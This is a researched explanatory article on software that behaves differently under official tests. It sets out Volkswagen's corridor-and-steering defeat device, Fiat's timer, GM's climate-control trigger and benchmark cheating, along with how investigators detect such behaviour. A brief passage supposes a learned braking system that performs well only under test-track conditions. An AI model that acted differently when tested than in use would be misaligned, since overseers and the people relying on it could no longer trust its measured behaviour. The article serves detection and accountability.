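# Detecting software that behaves differently when it is tested, from engine control to automated driving

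## What test-conditional behaviour is

Some products contain software that makes them behave better during an official test than in ordinary use. Diesel cars are the best-known example. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) measured the exhaust of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. On laboratory rollers, one car, Vehicle A, emitted 0.022 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a family of harmful exhaust gases) per kilometre, below the American limit of 0.043. On public roads in California, the same car averaged between 0.61 and 1.5 grams per kilometre depending on the route, or roughly 15 to 35 times the limit.

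Vehicle B also passed on the rollers but emitted 5 to 20 times the limit on the road. Vehicle C stayed close to the limit everywhere except on a mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. A scan for fault codes had found no faults in any of the three cars. The two with a large gap between roller and road emissions were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), and Volkswagen later admitted that their software could distinguish a test from normal driving.

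A product shows test-conditional behaviour when it behaves differently depending on whether the conditions of an official test are present. The definition concerns only what the product does, not whether anyone planned the difference or whether a law forbids it.

Test-conditional behaviour also occurs in products other than cars. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) mentions reports of a smartphone that ran at a higher clock speed when its software detected a benchmark (a standard program for comparing the speed of devices). The paper uses the term software doping for hidden functions that a manufacturer includes on purpose to favour some party against the interest of the user or of society. Much software doping has nothing to do with tests, such as software that makes a printer refuse another company's ink cartridges. Intent can also be hard to judge. Some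 iPhones stopped working after repairs by unauthorised shops, which looked like a punishment but was caused by a glitch in an update. For that reason, Barthe and colleagues leave intent out of the rest of their analysis.

### Four causes that look alike from outside

A product can do well in the test and badly outside it for at least four reasons. The examples that follow are invented.

The notorious kind of test-conditional behaviour uses deliberate test recognition, the part of the software that infers from its inputs whether a test may be under way. Suppose somebody writes a rule into a van's engine software whose only use is to pass the test. The software reads the speed of all four wheels. If the rear wheels stand still, as they do on rollers that turn only the front wheels, it runs the exhaust cleaning at full strength. As soon as the rear wheels turn, it cuts the cleaning back to save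 fuel.

Recognising a test does not by itself prove cheating, though. When a car is tested on rollers, its front wheels may spin while its rear wheels stand still, which produces the same sensor readings as a skid. The car may therefore need a special roller mode to keep its stability control from applying the brakes. An investigator who finds such a mode still has to find out what else it changes.

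A manufacturer can also tune a product to a known test without programming it to recognise the test. For example, a carmaker's engineers might know that the test never exceeds 120 km/h and never calls for hard acceleration. They might then spend a year and a half perfecting the exhaust cleaning within that range and two weeks on everything beyond it. The resulting car is as clean at a steady 80 km/h on a public road as it is on the test rollers, but it pollutes heavily at 150 km/h.

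Tuning can be hard to distinguish from recognising a test. Barthe and colleagues describe a toy emission controller that reads only the throttle position. For values that occur in the laboratory test, the program computes the normal dose of urea, a fluid that reduces NOx in the exhaust. For any other value, it uses a different formula. They count this as doping, yet an engineer could defend a similar table of values as optimisation for common driving. It helps to ask whether the input has any engineering bearing on the function it controls. Throttle position does, because it affects how much NOx an engine makes, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for the steering wheel angle to set the dose.

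Software can also respond legitimately to conditions that happen to be missing from the test. When a pickup tows a loaded horse trailer up a mountain pass on a hot afternoon, temperatures may come close to the point where parts fail. For a few minutes, its software reduces exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds exhaust back into the engine to lower NOx. The laboratory test doesn't include such a climb, so it never shows this behaviour. Scientific American's *What's Behind VW's Downfall and Secretive Emissions Deals* reports that most cars have software of this general kind and that carmakers negotiate the settings with American regulators in confidence. An outsider who measures high emissions on a hill therefore cannot easily look up what the regulator agreed to.

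The last cause requires no intention. Engineers build a learned system by automatically adjusting it until its outputs fit a large collection of recorded examples, rather than by writing each rule themselves. The system can come to depend on anything that regularly accompanied the right answer in those examples. For example, a pedestrian-braking system might learn mostly from test-track footage in which the dummies always stood on dry, pale concrete. It could then brake perfectly in the official track test but late on wet cobbles, because the pale concrete had become part of the pattern that triggers braking. The engineers would not have chosen this dependence, and they could not find it by reading the program, because it isn't written in any line of the code.

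*When Cars Lie* (Environmental Law Institute, 2017) points out that Volkswagen's program was of the older, rule-based kind, in which people wrote down the conditions. When software learns to behave differently under test, nobody has written those conditions. The behaviour can still become intentional if the manufacturer discovers it and sells the product anyway.

### How products get approved

An official test matters because permission to sell, or a legal declaration that a product complies, rests on it. There are two main arrangements.

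Type approval takes place before a vehicle is sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The authority may designate a testing laboratory or inspection body, called a "technical service", to carry out the tests. The manufacturer then certifies that the cars it produces conform to the approved type, so the authority's judgement about a few test vehicles covers every later copy. According to the VDA, the German carmakers' association, the older European procedure mainly tested prototypes before approval, and the 2018 reform required member states to regularly spot-check models already on the market.

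Under the United States' system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. The agency does not approve vehicles or equipment, according to a letter in NHTSA's *Interpretation File Search*. NHTSA (2020) also holds that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own compliance tests, and that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests on it.

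In the United States, a carmaker needs emissions certification from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new car, and to sell it in California it also needs certification from that state's air regulator. For safety rules, the carmaker declares compliance itself. The same diesel car therefore went through an approval for its exhaust but only a self-declaration for its brakes. Driving software comes under the safety rules, so it is also self-declared.

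### Why tests are standardised and published

Laboratories test emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that holds a car in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a test cycle, a published profile of speed over time. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American cycle, the FTP-75. It lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h, and imitates a city trip with frequent stops and a cold and a hot start. The protocol also fixes the temperature of the laboratory and the condition of the vehicle.

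This precision makes results repeatable. Without it, they can vary widely, as the road measurements show. Thompson and colleagues drove Vehicle A twice over the same highway route and measured 0.41 grams of NOx per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on the other. On the dirtier run, the car had met rush-hour traffic and had also been burning soot out of its particle filter, so nobody could say how much each had contributed. A limit that the same car passes one day and fails the next is hard to enforce and doesn't allow a fair comparison between manufacturers.

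Publishing the test conditions also makes a test fairer. An independent laboratory can repeat the test and dispute the result, and a carmaker can find out what an engine will have to do before designing it. Scientific American reports that Daniel Carder, one of the West Virginia researchers, thinks carmakers often exceed their limits by mistake, sometimes because nobody told them the exact test conditions. He compares them to students with only a vague idea of what an exam will cover. The article suggests more openness about test conditions as a remedy.

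A dishonest manufacturer reads the same documents, so it knows years ahead what speed the car will hold at every second of the test, how long the test will last and how warm the room will be. Engineers call exploiting this knowledge "cycle beating". At the time of the Volkswagen affair, the European Union used a single cycle, the New European Driving Cycle, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls reliance on one cycle a major weakness where fraud is the concern. Many countries have since moved to the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Cycle, which is also public. With any cycle, a regulator can make the test less predictable only by making it somewhat less repeatable and somewhat less fair to honest firms.

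### What the test cannot see

An emission test of this kind is black-box testing, in which the laboratory controls what goes into the product and measures what comes out without seeing the code. This works well against ordinary faults, but it can miss software that recognises the test, because the laboratory reproduces exactly the conditions in which the product behaves well. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that classical testing and verification techniques cannot uncover doped software, which, unlike buggy software, does what its maker wanted. The product's owner usually cannot inspect the code either, because it is proprietary.

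In a car, this code runs on the engine control unit, the computer that manages the engine. It works in a loop, reading sensors (vehicle speed, air pressure, coolant temperature, accelerator pedal position and many others) and using the readings to set the fuel injection, exhaust recirculation and urea dose.

Carmakers often do not write this software. In the vehicles that Contag and colleagues examined, the supplier Bosch had built the unit and written the code, and the researchers found no evidence that carmakers had written any of it. The carmakers supplied the calibration, the numerical values that fit general-purpose software to one model. A function can therefore be in the code of many models but affect only those whose calibration switches it on. An investigator who reads the code without the calibration may not learn what a given car does, and responsibility may be split between the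 supplier and the carmaker.

A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human remains responsible for supervising it. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task without human supervision, but only within stated conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. These conditions make up its operational design domain. A robotaxi designed for dry city streets below 60 km/h should behave differently in a snowstorm, for instance by pulling over, so a change in behaviour at the edge of the domain can be what its designers promised. Parts of these systems are learned from data, so their behaviour can come to depend on test conditions by accident as well as by design.

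### What an investigator must establish

A sensible first step is to establish whether behaviour differs at all, by measuring the same vehicle, in working order, inside and outside the test with instruments that agree with each other. Thompson and colleagues ran their portable equipment alongside the laboratory's on Vehicle B and measured 0.015 grams of NOx per kilometre, compared with the laboratory's 0.018. That difference is not trivial, but it cannot account for a fifteenfold gap.

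The next question, whether the test conditions explain the difference, is much harder to answer. Hills, traffic, temperature and filter cleaning all change emissions. Some of these could be discounted in the 2014 measurements. The road trips began with warm engines, which should have made them cleaner than a laboratory test that includes a cold start. On the US06, a more aggressive laboratory cycle, Vehicle A emitted about 1.58 times the limit when it was not cleaning its filter, only about a ninth of its lowest road average. But Thompson and colleagues also listed innocent or semi-innocent reasons why Vehicle B might do so much worse than Vehicle C, which had similar technology. These included an undersized catalyst and a urea dose kept low so that owners would refill the tank less often. They did not allege cheating, and their measurements alone would not have supported the charge.

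One shortcut is to judge by how much a car emits. The ICCT later set emission thresholds for European diesels above which it considers a prohibited device "likely" or "almost certainly" present, based on expected engine behaviour and data from other vehicles. These thresholds help investigators choose which cars to examine, but exceeding one does not show what mechanism caused the emissions.

Better evidence comes from repeating the official test with one thing changed. If emissions jump when somebody turns the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers, investigators would suspect that the software recognises the test. If emissions stay low wherever speed and load match the test cycle, and rise only outside that range, the car was probably tuned to the test. A legitimate protective response should start when the engine really is hot or heavily loaded, and stop when the engine no longer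 needs protection. For a learned system, the investigator has to guess which features of the test were also common in the training data and vary those, and there may be a great many candidates.

Investigators can sensibly ask whether a difference in behaviour is unlawful or unsafe only after they have shown what causes it. Emissions law permits some differences, such as certain measures to protect the engine, and manufacturers and courts have disagreed about how far the permission goes. A difference can also be unsafe without being unlawful. For example, a car whose braking system depends on pale concrete may break no written rule and still run over a pedestrian. Alleging fraud before demonstrating the cause is risky for investigators, because the manufacturer can reply that the road was steep and the day was hot. In Volkswagen's case, the road measurements appeared in May 2014 and the EPA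 issued its notice of violation in September 2015. Scientific American reports that the company explained itself only after regulators had said they would not certify its 2016 models until it did.

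## How software recognises a test and switches behaviour

In September 2015, Volkswagen disclosed to American regulators that its diesel engines had a second calibration, intended to run only during certification testing. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that three successive generations of the engine had this second calibration. A car with two calibrations needs some way of choosing between them. Contag and colleagues therefore divide a defeat device (the legal term for a design that makes emission controls work less well in normal use than in the test) into a monitor and a modification. The monitor checks whether readings from the car rule out an emission test, and if they do, the modification changes how the engine runs.

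The monitor keeps the engine in its clean mode until some reading fails to fit any test that the manufacturer expects. It defaults to clean mode because if it mistook a real test for ordinary driving even once, the car would pollute in front of the laboratory's instruments and might not get its certificate. Mistaking ordinary driving for a test only makes the car run clean for a while on a public road, with some extra fuel use and wear, which the manufacturer can tolerate on most trips. Contag and colleagues conclude that the monitor need not be accurate, as long as its error is one-sided.

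A monitor is easy to build because any reading that never occurs in the test can trigger the switch. An ordinary trip can resemble a test for several minutes, so an investigator who measures a short drive through town may find no excess emissions from a car with a defeat device.

### Volkswagen's "acoustic condition"

In its documentation for the engine control unit, Bosch calls Volkswagen's monitor the *kundenspezifische Akustikbedingung*, or customer-specific acoustic condition. According to New York's lawsuit against Volkswagen, as reported by Fortune (2016), the name goes back to 1999. Audi engineers working on a 3-litre diesel had found a way to remove the engine's clatter at start-up, but the method made the cars exceed European emission limits. Audi responded with defeat-device software that it named the "Acoustic Function", which Volkswagen engineers adapted for American cars in 2006.

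Volkswagen has since confirmed that the idea came from Audi, in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department as part of its guilty plea. The statement includes a May 2006 email in which a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that the function was active nearly all the time in their current data. He called it "pure" cycle beating and told them they could not use it in that form. UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017) describes the label as a euphemism for emission test conditions.

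The monitor outputs a single variable. The engine runs in test mode when the variable is 1 and in normal driving mode when it is 0. Contag and colleagues worked out what sets the variable, mainly from Bosch's function sheets, which are block diagrams of each function in the software. They got the sheets from car-tuning websites, so they could not be certain they were authentic, but the acoustic condition in the sheets matched the firmware code.

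When the engine starts, the software sets the variable to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil are all between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. These limits are so wide that almost every trip begins in test mode. Volkswagen could have chosen far tighter ones, because a laboratory keeps its temperature within a narrow range. A car started on a high mountain pass is one of the few exceptions and runs in normal mode from the first minute.

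After that, the program checks whether to cancel test mode. The earliest versions, from 2005 and 2006, cancelled it a set time after the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, or after a set number of engine revolutions. From May 2007, the program also measured the time since the car first exceeded a low speed and the distance it had covered. It compared these with stored pairs of curves that give the minimum and maximum distance for every moment of a trip. On a graph of distance against time, each pair forms a corridor, and several of Volkswagen's corridors closely follow a known test cycle.

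If the car's distance ever falls outside a corridor, the program excludes that corridor for the rest of the trip. Once it has excluded every corridor, it sets the variable to 0. Small driving errors affect distance less than speed. If a test driver brakes a second late, the car's speed is wrong for that second, but the distance it has travelled is still almost exactly right.

The function sheets contain no corridors in 2005 and 2006, five from May 2007 and seven from January 2009, and later firmware had ten. Each additional corridor lets the software recognise another test, but it also keeps emissions low on a few more ordinary trips.

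### One laboratory run and one commute

Suppose the software holds two corridors, each extending 2 km to either side of the distance a car would cover at a steady speed. That speed is 34 km/h for the city corridor, the average of the American FTP-75 cycle, and 78 km/h for the highway corridor, the average of a highway cycle. Volkswagen's real corridors bend with each cycle's stops and faster stretches.

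In the laboratory, the car starts cold at room temperature, so the program sets the variable to 1. After a few minutes the car is too slow for the highway corridor, and the program rules that corridor out. This doesn't affect the engine, because the car still fits the city corridor. Ten minutes into the run, a car at the average pace has covered 5.7 km, which is within the corridor's range of 3.7 to 7.7 km. After about 23 minutes the driver switches the engine off before the cycle's hot start. At the restart the program checks temperatures and pressure again and sets the variable back to 1. The rest of the test repeats the opening of the cycle, so the car fits the corridor again and the instruments record only the clean mode throughout.

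The next morning, the same car leaves a suburban driveway, drives on residential streets at 30 km/h for four minutes, and then joins a motorway at 110 km/h. The variable again starts at 1.

| Time since start | Distance covered | City corridor | Highway corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min 30 s | 1.3 km | up to 3.4 km | 1.3 to 5.3 km |
| 4 min | 2.0 km | 0.3 to 4.3 km | 3.2 to 7.2 km |
| 5 min 48 s | 5.3 km | 1.3 to 5.3 km | 5.5 to 9.5 km |
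| 6 min 15 s | 6.1 km | 1.5 to 5.5 km | 6.1 to 10.1 km |

After two and a half minutes, the car has travelled too short a distance for the highway corridor, and the program excludes that corridor. At 5 minutes 48 seconds, less than two minutes after joining the motorway, the car has travelled too far for the city corridor. No corridor remains, so the variable falls to 0 and the engine changes to normal mode for the rest of the trip. Half a minute later, the car's distance would fit the highway corridor again, and the engine would return to test mode without the stored mark that keeps this corridor excluded.

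A traffic jam can also take the car out of the city corridor, because the car covers too little distance. If the car had stood still from the fourth minute, it would have dropped out after about seven minutes. A neighbour who crosses town at a steady 35 km/h for twenty minutes stays inside the corridor, so the car's emissions stay low all the way to work.

### Why Volkswagen added the steering wheel

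Mistaking ordinary driving for a test does not endanger a car's certificate, but it can damage the car. According to the statement of facts, parts began to fail around 2012 in some 2-litre cars on American roads. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving. They had not designed the cars to run that way for long, and the extra stress on the exhaust system could explain the failures.

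The engineers responded by reversing the default, so that cars started in what they called "street mode" and changed to "dyno mode" only when the software recognised a test. This was riskier than the older design, because software that has to recognise a test can miss one. To make recognition more reliable, the engineers activated a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Some employees objected and asked for a decision from higher up. A senior supervisor authorised the function in about April 2013, and Volkswagen put it into new cars and later, through software updates during maintenance, into cars already on the road. The company told regulators and customers that the update of around 2014 was meant to improve the cars.

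Contag and colleagues found a steering check in four versions of firmware for the Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating. In their reconstruction, the check applies to three of the ten corridors. These three are much looser than the others, and one is so wide that ten known test cycles fit inside it. Without the steering check, such a corridor would keep many ordinary trips in test mode. With it, the program also excludes the corridor if the steering wheel stays more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second. A turn at a junction is usually enough to exclude it, while a car on the rollers would keep it for the whole test. The check therefore allowed Volkswagen to cover more tests without making its cars run clean for longer on the road.

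### What changes in the engine, and what the carmaker gains

The corridors affect the exhaust only indirectly, through other functions in the engine control unit that read the acoustic variable and use it to choose between two sets of values. In the function sheets of 2005, only the functions for fuel injection and fuel pressure referred to this variable. By 2008, functions for the air supply, the particle filter and, in some versions, the urea system also referred to it.

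The variable changes how the program corrects the quantity of the small pilot injections that precede the main one. The correction is a fixed amount in test mode and depends on engine speed in normal mode. The variable also selects between different corrections to the amount of fresh air the engine should take in, which determines how much exhaust is recirculated.

Exhaust gas recirculation produces extra soot, which collects in the particle filter. The engine has to burn the filter clean about every 500 km, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. Contag and colleagues cite New York's claim that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to meet a standard of 120,000 miles. Reducing recirculation on the road produces less soot and makes the filter last longer, but increases NOx emissions.

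Using less urea has benefits that are easier for a buyer to notice. Volkswagen admitted that its 3-litre cars injected less urea in regular driving than under test. The cars could therefore go further between services and did not need a larger urea tank, which would have taken up boot space. The company considered both advantages important for selling the cars in the United States.

### Timers

According to the EPA's allegations, summarised in DieselNet's *US EPA finds illegal emission strategy in Volkswagen 3 L engines* (2015), the 3-litre engines also had a different kind of monitor. When the software detected the start of an FTP-75 test, it selected a "temperature conditioning" mode, in which the engine itself produced less NOx and its hotter exhaust warmed the catalyst quickly, so that the urea began to work early. The mode ended one second after the 1,370-second mark, when the laboratory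 would normally have switched the engine off. If a trip did not begin like the test, the car went straight to normal mode and emitted up to nine times the permitted NOx.

Contag and colleagues found an even simpler timer in firmware for the Fiat 500X, a small diesel SUV. It controls a NOx storage catalyst, which traps the gas for 30 to 300 seconds and then needs purging. To purge it, the engine burns a richer mixture of fuel and air for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses more fuel and produces more soot. Purging less often saves fuel and sends less soot to the particle filter, but more NOx leaves the exhaust pipe.

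The Fiat's software contains two nearly identical sets of rules for starting a purge. Bosch's function sheet labels one "homologation", meaning official approval, and the other "real driving". The homologation rules can start a purge only during the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes 40 seconds) after the engine starts, and only until the car has burned 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit is passed, only the real-driving rules apply, and the car purges less often. A timer can make this switch without using corridors or steering angle, as long as its limit is longer than the test.

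A week before a German environmental group accused the Fiat 500X of exceeding emission limits, Fiat Chrysler announced that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only in the laboratory. Read literally, the statement is compatible with a timer, which does not detect the test rollers and also keeps the car cleaner on the road for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds of every trip. The same reading would excuse any device that its designers had timed to the known length of the test. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device by the time Contag and colleagues published their analysis.

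### An air-conditioning switch

General Motors' Cadillacs of the early 1990s changed their fuel mixture without a separate monitor to detect a test. In 1991 the company designed a new engine chip after customers complained of stalling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995). The chip enriched the fuel mixture whenever the climate control was on, for heating or cooling, and carbon monoxide emissions rose to as much as 10 grams per mile, against a limit of 3.4. The official test at the time was run with the air conditioning off, so the laboratory never measured the richer mixture. Contag and colleagues argue that the climate control served as the monitor, since a car with its air conditioning running could not be in a test.

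General Motors pointed out in an article for WardsAuto that the cars met every standard in the official test and that the whole industry enriched fuel in this way. An air-conditioning compressor puts a load on the engine, so some enrichment had an engineering purpose. The dispute was over when to enrich the fuel. The government wanted the richer mixture only while the compressor was engaged, but General Motors had tied it to the climate-control setting, which could be on while the compressor was disengaged.

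The replacement chip cut carbon monoxide emissions with the climate control on by more than half, the Justice Department (1996) reported, and General Motors' own tests found that the cars drove just as well. This gives some support to the government's view, since the original enrichment had apparently gone well beyond what was needed to prevent stalling. It does not establish that anyone chose the trigger because the test left it out, and General Motors settled without admitting guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The Cadillac is harder to judge than the Volkswagen because its software contained nothing that referred to a test.

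### Who wrote the code and who set the values

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine control units and their code, created both the Volkswagen and the Fiat defeat devices, which the carmakers then enabled through their calibration. For Volkswagen, Bosch wrote a general function that compares a trip with corridors, each bounded by a pair of curves whose values were calibration data. A carmaker could disable a corridor by entering limits that no trip can satisfy, so that the program would exclude it at once. Six firmware versions for the Volkswagen Amarok pickup from April 2013 have the corridors deactivated, while four versions from the following month have active corridors that match European test cycles.

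The Fiat's time limit of 1,600 seconds, its fuel limit and the switches that enable the two sets of rules are also calibration values. But the labels "homologation" and "real driving" come from Bosch's own function sheet, so Bosch's engineers almost certainly understood what the rules were for, although the labels don't show who asked for the rules.

The supplier may have done more than write neutral code for the carmaker to use, though the details of the contracts are not public. California alleges in its case against Bosch, in the State Impact Center's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Abatement, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that the company supplied Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler with "software programming and/or calibration services" as well as hardware and software. If that is right, Bosch also helped set the calibration values.

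Other firms can also be involved. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering contractor IAV worked with a co-conspirator to design, test and implement the software for Volkswagen's American diesels. The code and calibration do not show who requested a function or who knew its purpose, so an investigator who wants to assign responsibility also needs the correspondence between the firms. Bosch's later settlement with New York addresses part of this problem. The *Civil Consent Order and Judgment* (2019), archived by the National Association of Attorneys General, provides for rules on when and how Bosch will check whether its software could operate as a defeat device, and for a record of each check.

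## Manufacturers found to have done it

A company can pay a billion dollars to settle a case over a defeat device and still deny having built one. Settlements let both sides avoid a trial, so the size of a payment is a poor guide to what the software did. The table therefore gives each case one of four labels. "Admitted" means that the company pleaded guilty. "Found" means that a court or other authority ruled against it. "Settled" means that it paid or offered a remedy without admitting the charge. "Alleged" means that somebody published evidence but no plea, ruling or settlement followed.

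| Product | Signal relied on | What changed | Who discovered it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors Cadillacs, model years 1991–95 | Climate control switched on | Richer fuel; carbon monoxide up to three times the limit | EPA engineers, in research tests outside the official cycle | Settled, 1995: about $45 million |
| Truck engines from seven makers | Highway driving conditions | NOx up to three times the limit | EPA engineers on the road, and a competitor's tip | Settled, 1998: over $1 billion |
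| Volkswagen group diesels | Fit with a test cycle, later also steering angle | NOx up to 40 times the American limit | West Virginia researchers, on the road | Admitted, 2017: $4.3 billion, after $15.7 billion in earlier settlements |
| Fiat 500X | Time since engine start, fuel burned | Fewer purges of the NOx catalyst | Road tests, then researchers reading the firmware | Alleged |
| Fiat Chrysler Jeeps and Ram pickups, United States | Conditions of the federal test cycles | More NOx in ordinary driving | EPA, in extra tests after the Volkswagen affair | Admitted, 2022 |
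| Daimler's Mercedes-Benz diesels, United States | Several undisclosed functions | More NOx in ordinary driving | American regulators | Settled, 2020 |
| Cummins diesel engines | Not specified | Weaker emission controls | American regulators | Settled, 2024: $1.675 billion penalty |
| Nvidia graphics drivers | A known benchmark program | Drawing shortcuts that raised the score | The benchmark's publisher, 2003 | Alleged |
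| Samsung Galaxy S4 phone | Known benchmark programs | Higher clock speed | Hardware reviewers, 2013 | Settled, 2019: payments to American owners |
| Intel compiler | Code of one benchmark program | Faster output for that program | SPEC, the benchmark body | Found, 2024 |
| LG refrigerators, Australia | Room conditions like a test laboratory's | Energy-saving mode | A consumer group, 2010 | Settled: compensation for buyers |

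Other defeat-device cases could be added to this list. The EPA accused Volkswagen and Chrysler of using defeat devices as early as 1973. In June 1998 Honda settled for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). But "defeat device" is a broad legal category, and a defeat-device settlement does not establish that any software recognised a test.

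### Cadillacs and trucks

General Motors lent the EPA the Cadillac on which the agency found the problem. The ICCT's *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* explains that Congress had told the EPA in 1990 to make its test more like real driving, and the agency's engineers were using the car to try out new driving cycles, some with the air conditioning on. Those runs revealed the carbon monoxide that the ordinary test had missed.

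The agency's enforcement office then found company records showing that General Motors technicians knew what the new calibration did to emissions and had concealed the information. The ICCT treats these records as the ultimate proof of intent. WardsAuto's *Cadillac Recall to Cost GM $45 Million* reports that General Motors denied knowing emissions would exceed the legal limit when it added the chip. Because the company settled, no judge weighed the records against the denial. Even if taken as accurate, the records do not explain why the company chose that trigger.

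Only $11 million of the $45 million was a fine. The Justice Department put the cost of recalling and refitting 470,000 cars at more than $25 million, with up to $8.75 million more for projects to offset the pollution, such as buying back old cars. General Motors had designed the chip in 1991 and the EPA noticed its effect in the autumn of 1993, but the affected cars included 1995 models.

The truck case also began as research. In the late 1990s an EPA engineer, Leo Breton, invented an instrument that measured a vehicle's exhaust while it drove. His colleagues fitted it to a couple of trucks and drove them around Virginia to collect data for a new regulation, and they saw the emission controls behaving unexpectedly. Around the same time, an engine manufacturer that has remained anonymous sent the agency data on odd behaviour in its competitors' engines.

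The early instrument was too inaccurate to support charges in court, but it gave the EPA a lot of data cheaply, with readings two, three or ten times the standard. The agency then required manufacturers to bring in engines, which it ran on the official cycle and then on slightly modified cycles. The results were very different, and the EPA thought a defeat device was the most reasonable explanation. According to the ICCT, that question was resolved quickly, and the negotiations took far longer. The agency had leverage because it could withhold the certificates the companies needed to sell new engines. These seven companies held about 95 per cent of the American market.

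The complaint covered an estimated 1.3 million engines, which in 1998 emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx, or 6 per cent of all NOx from American vehicles and industry. Civil penalties came to $83.4 million. The companies were also to spend more than $850 million, by the EPA's estimate, on building cleaner engines, making old ones cleaner when they were rebuilt, recalling pickups and testing. They were to spend another $109.5 million on projects to lower NOx emissions.

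The engine makers never admitted guilt. A commentator in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking blames the EPA for imprecise rules and for a test designed around mechanical fuel injection, which electronic controls had superseded. The manufacturers claimed that the agency had known about their strategies and condoned them long before 1997, and Transport Topics' *House Panel Probes EPA's Actions* reports that a congressional committee looked into this. The EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* states that the engines contained illegal defeat devices, but no court ruled that they did.

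The industry's complaint has some merit. A test without sustained highway driving gives engineers a strong incentive to tune for fuel economy on the highway, and the software doesn't need to recognize the test for this to work. The results from the modified cycles are harder to explain this way. If a small change to the laboratory routine produced very different emissions, the software was probably responding to something more specific than the difference between town and highway driving.

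### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's case is the best documented because the company confessed. It pleaded guilty in a Detroit court to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The plea covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million diesels worldwide, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*.

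After the West Virginia measurements appeared in 2014, California's regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how employees replied for over 18 months with test results, data and presentations meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults. The company also admitted destroying documents. The regulators had a measured difference from the start of this exchange but did not know its cause.

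In its plea agreement of January 2017, Volkswagen accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Separate civil settlements added $1.5 billion, made up of $1.45 billion for environmental and customs claims and $50 million for a claim about car loans. Volkswagen had already agreed in 2016 to settlements of $14.7 billion for its 2-litre cars and $1 billion for its 3-litre cars. These come to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States, though much of the money went on the cars themselves and on environmental projects. Only about one in twenty of the affected cars was in the United States. Volkswagen has put its total costs from the affair at over €30 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal* (2025).

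German courts are still deciding which employees are guilty, a question that a company's plea does not settle. In 2023 a Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, and two engineers of fraud after they confessed. Stadler received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* notes that this judgment is final. Stadler's conviction concerned what he did after the scandal broke. The court held that he must have known by July 2016 at the latest that emission values might have been manipulated, and that he let sales continue until early 2018.

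In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of nearly four years. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months. The other two, a former head of development for the Volkswagen brand and a head of department for diesel emissions, received suspended sentences. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) puts the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. All four have appealed, calling themselves scapegoats, so their convictions are not final.

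A second Munich trial opened in February 2026 against two former Audi board members, Ulrich Hackenberg and Stefan Knirsch, and two senior engineers. Reuters' *Ex-Vorstände von Audi wegen Dieselskandal vor Gericht* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse one of the engineers of working to get manipulated software into 434,420 cars. All four defendants deny the charges. The judges proposed a deal with suspended sentences of six to twelve months, but the prosecutors insisted on prison terms that the court could suspend only if the defendants confessed. The talks failed in April.

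The presiding judge explained the lenient offer by saying that the group's own targets had put engineers under pressure to solve almost unsolvable problems. Reuters' *Deal im Audi-Strafprozess gescheitert* (2026) links this to an argument from earlier trials that nobody could have built the advertised clean diesel within the limits the company had set. If so, a supervisor could start by checking products whose makers have promised something their competitors cannot achieve.

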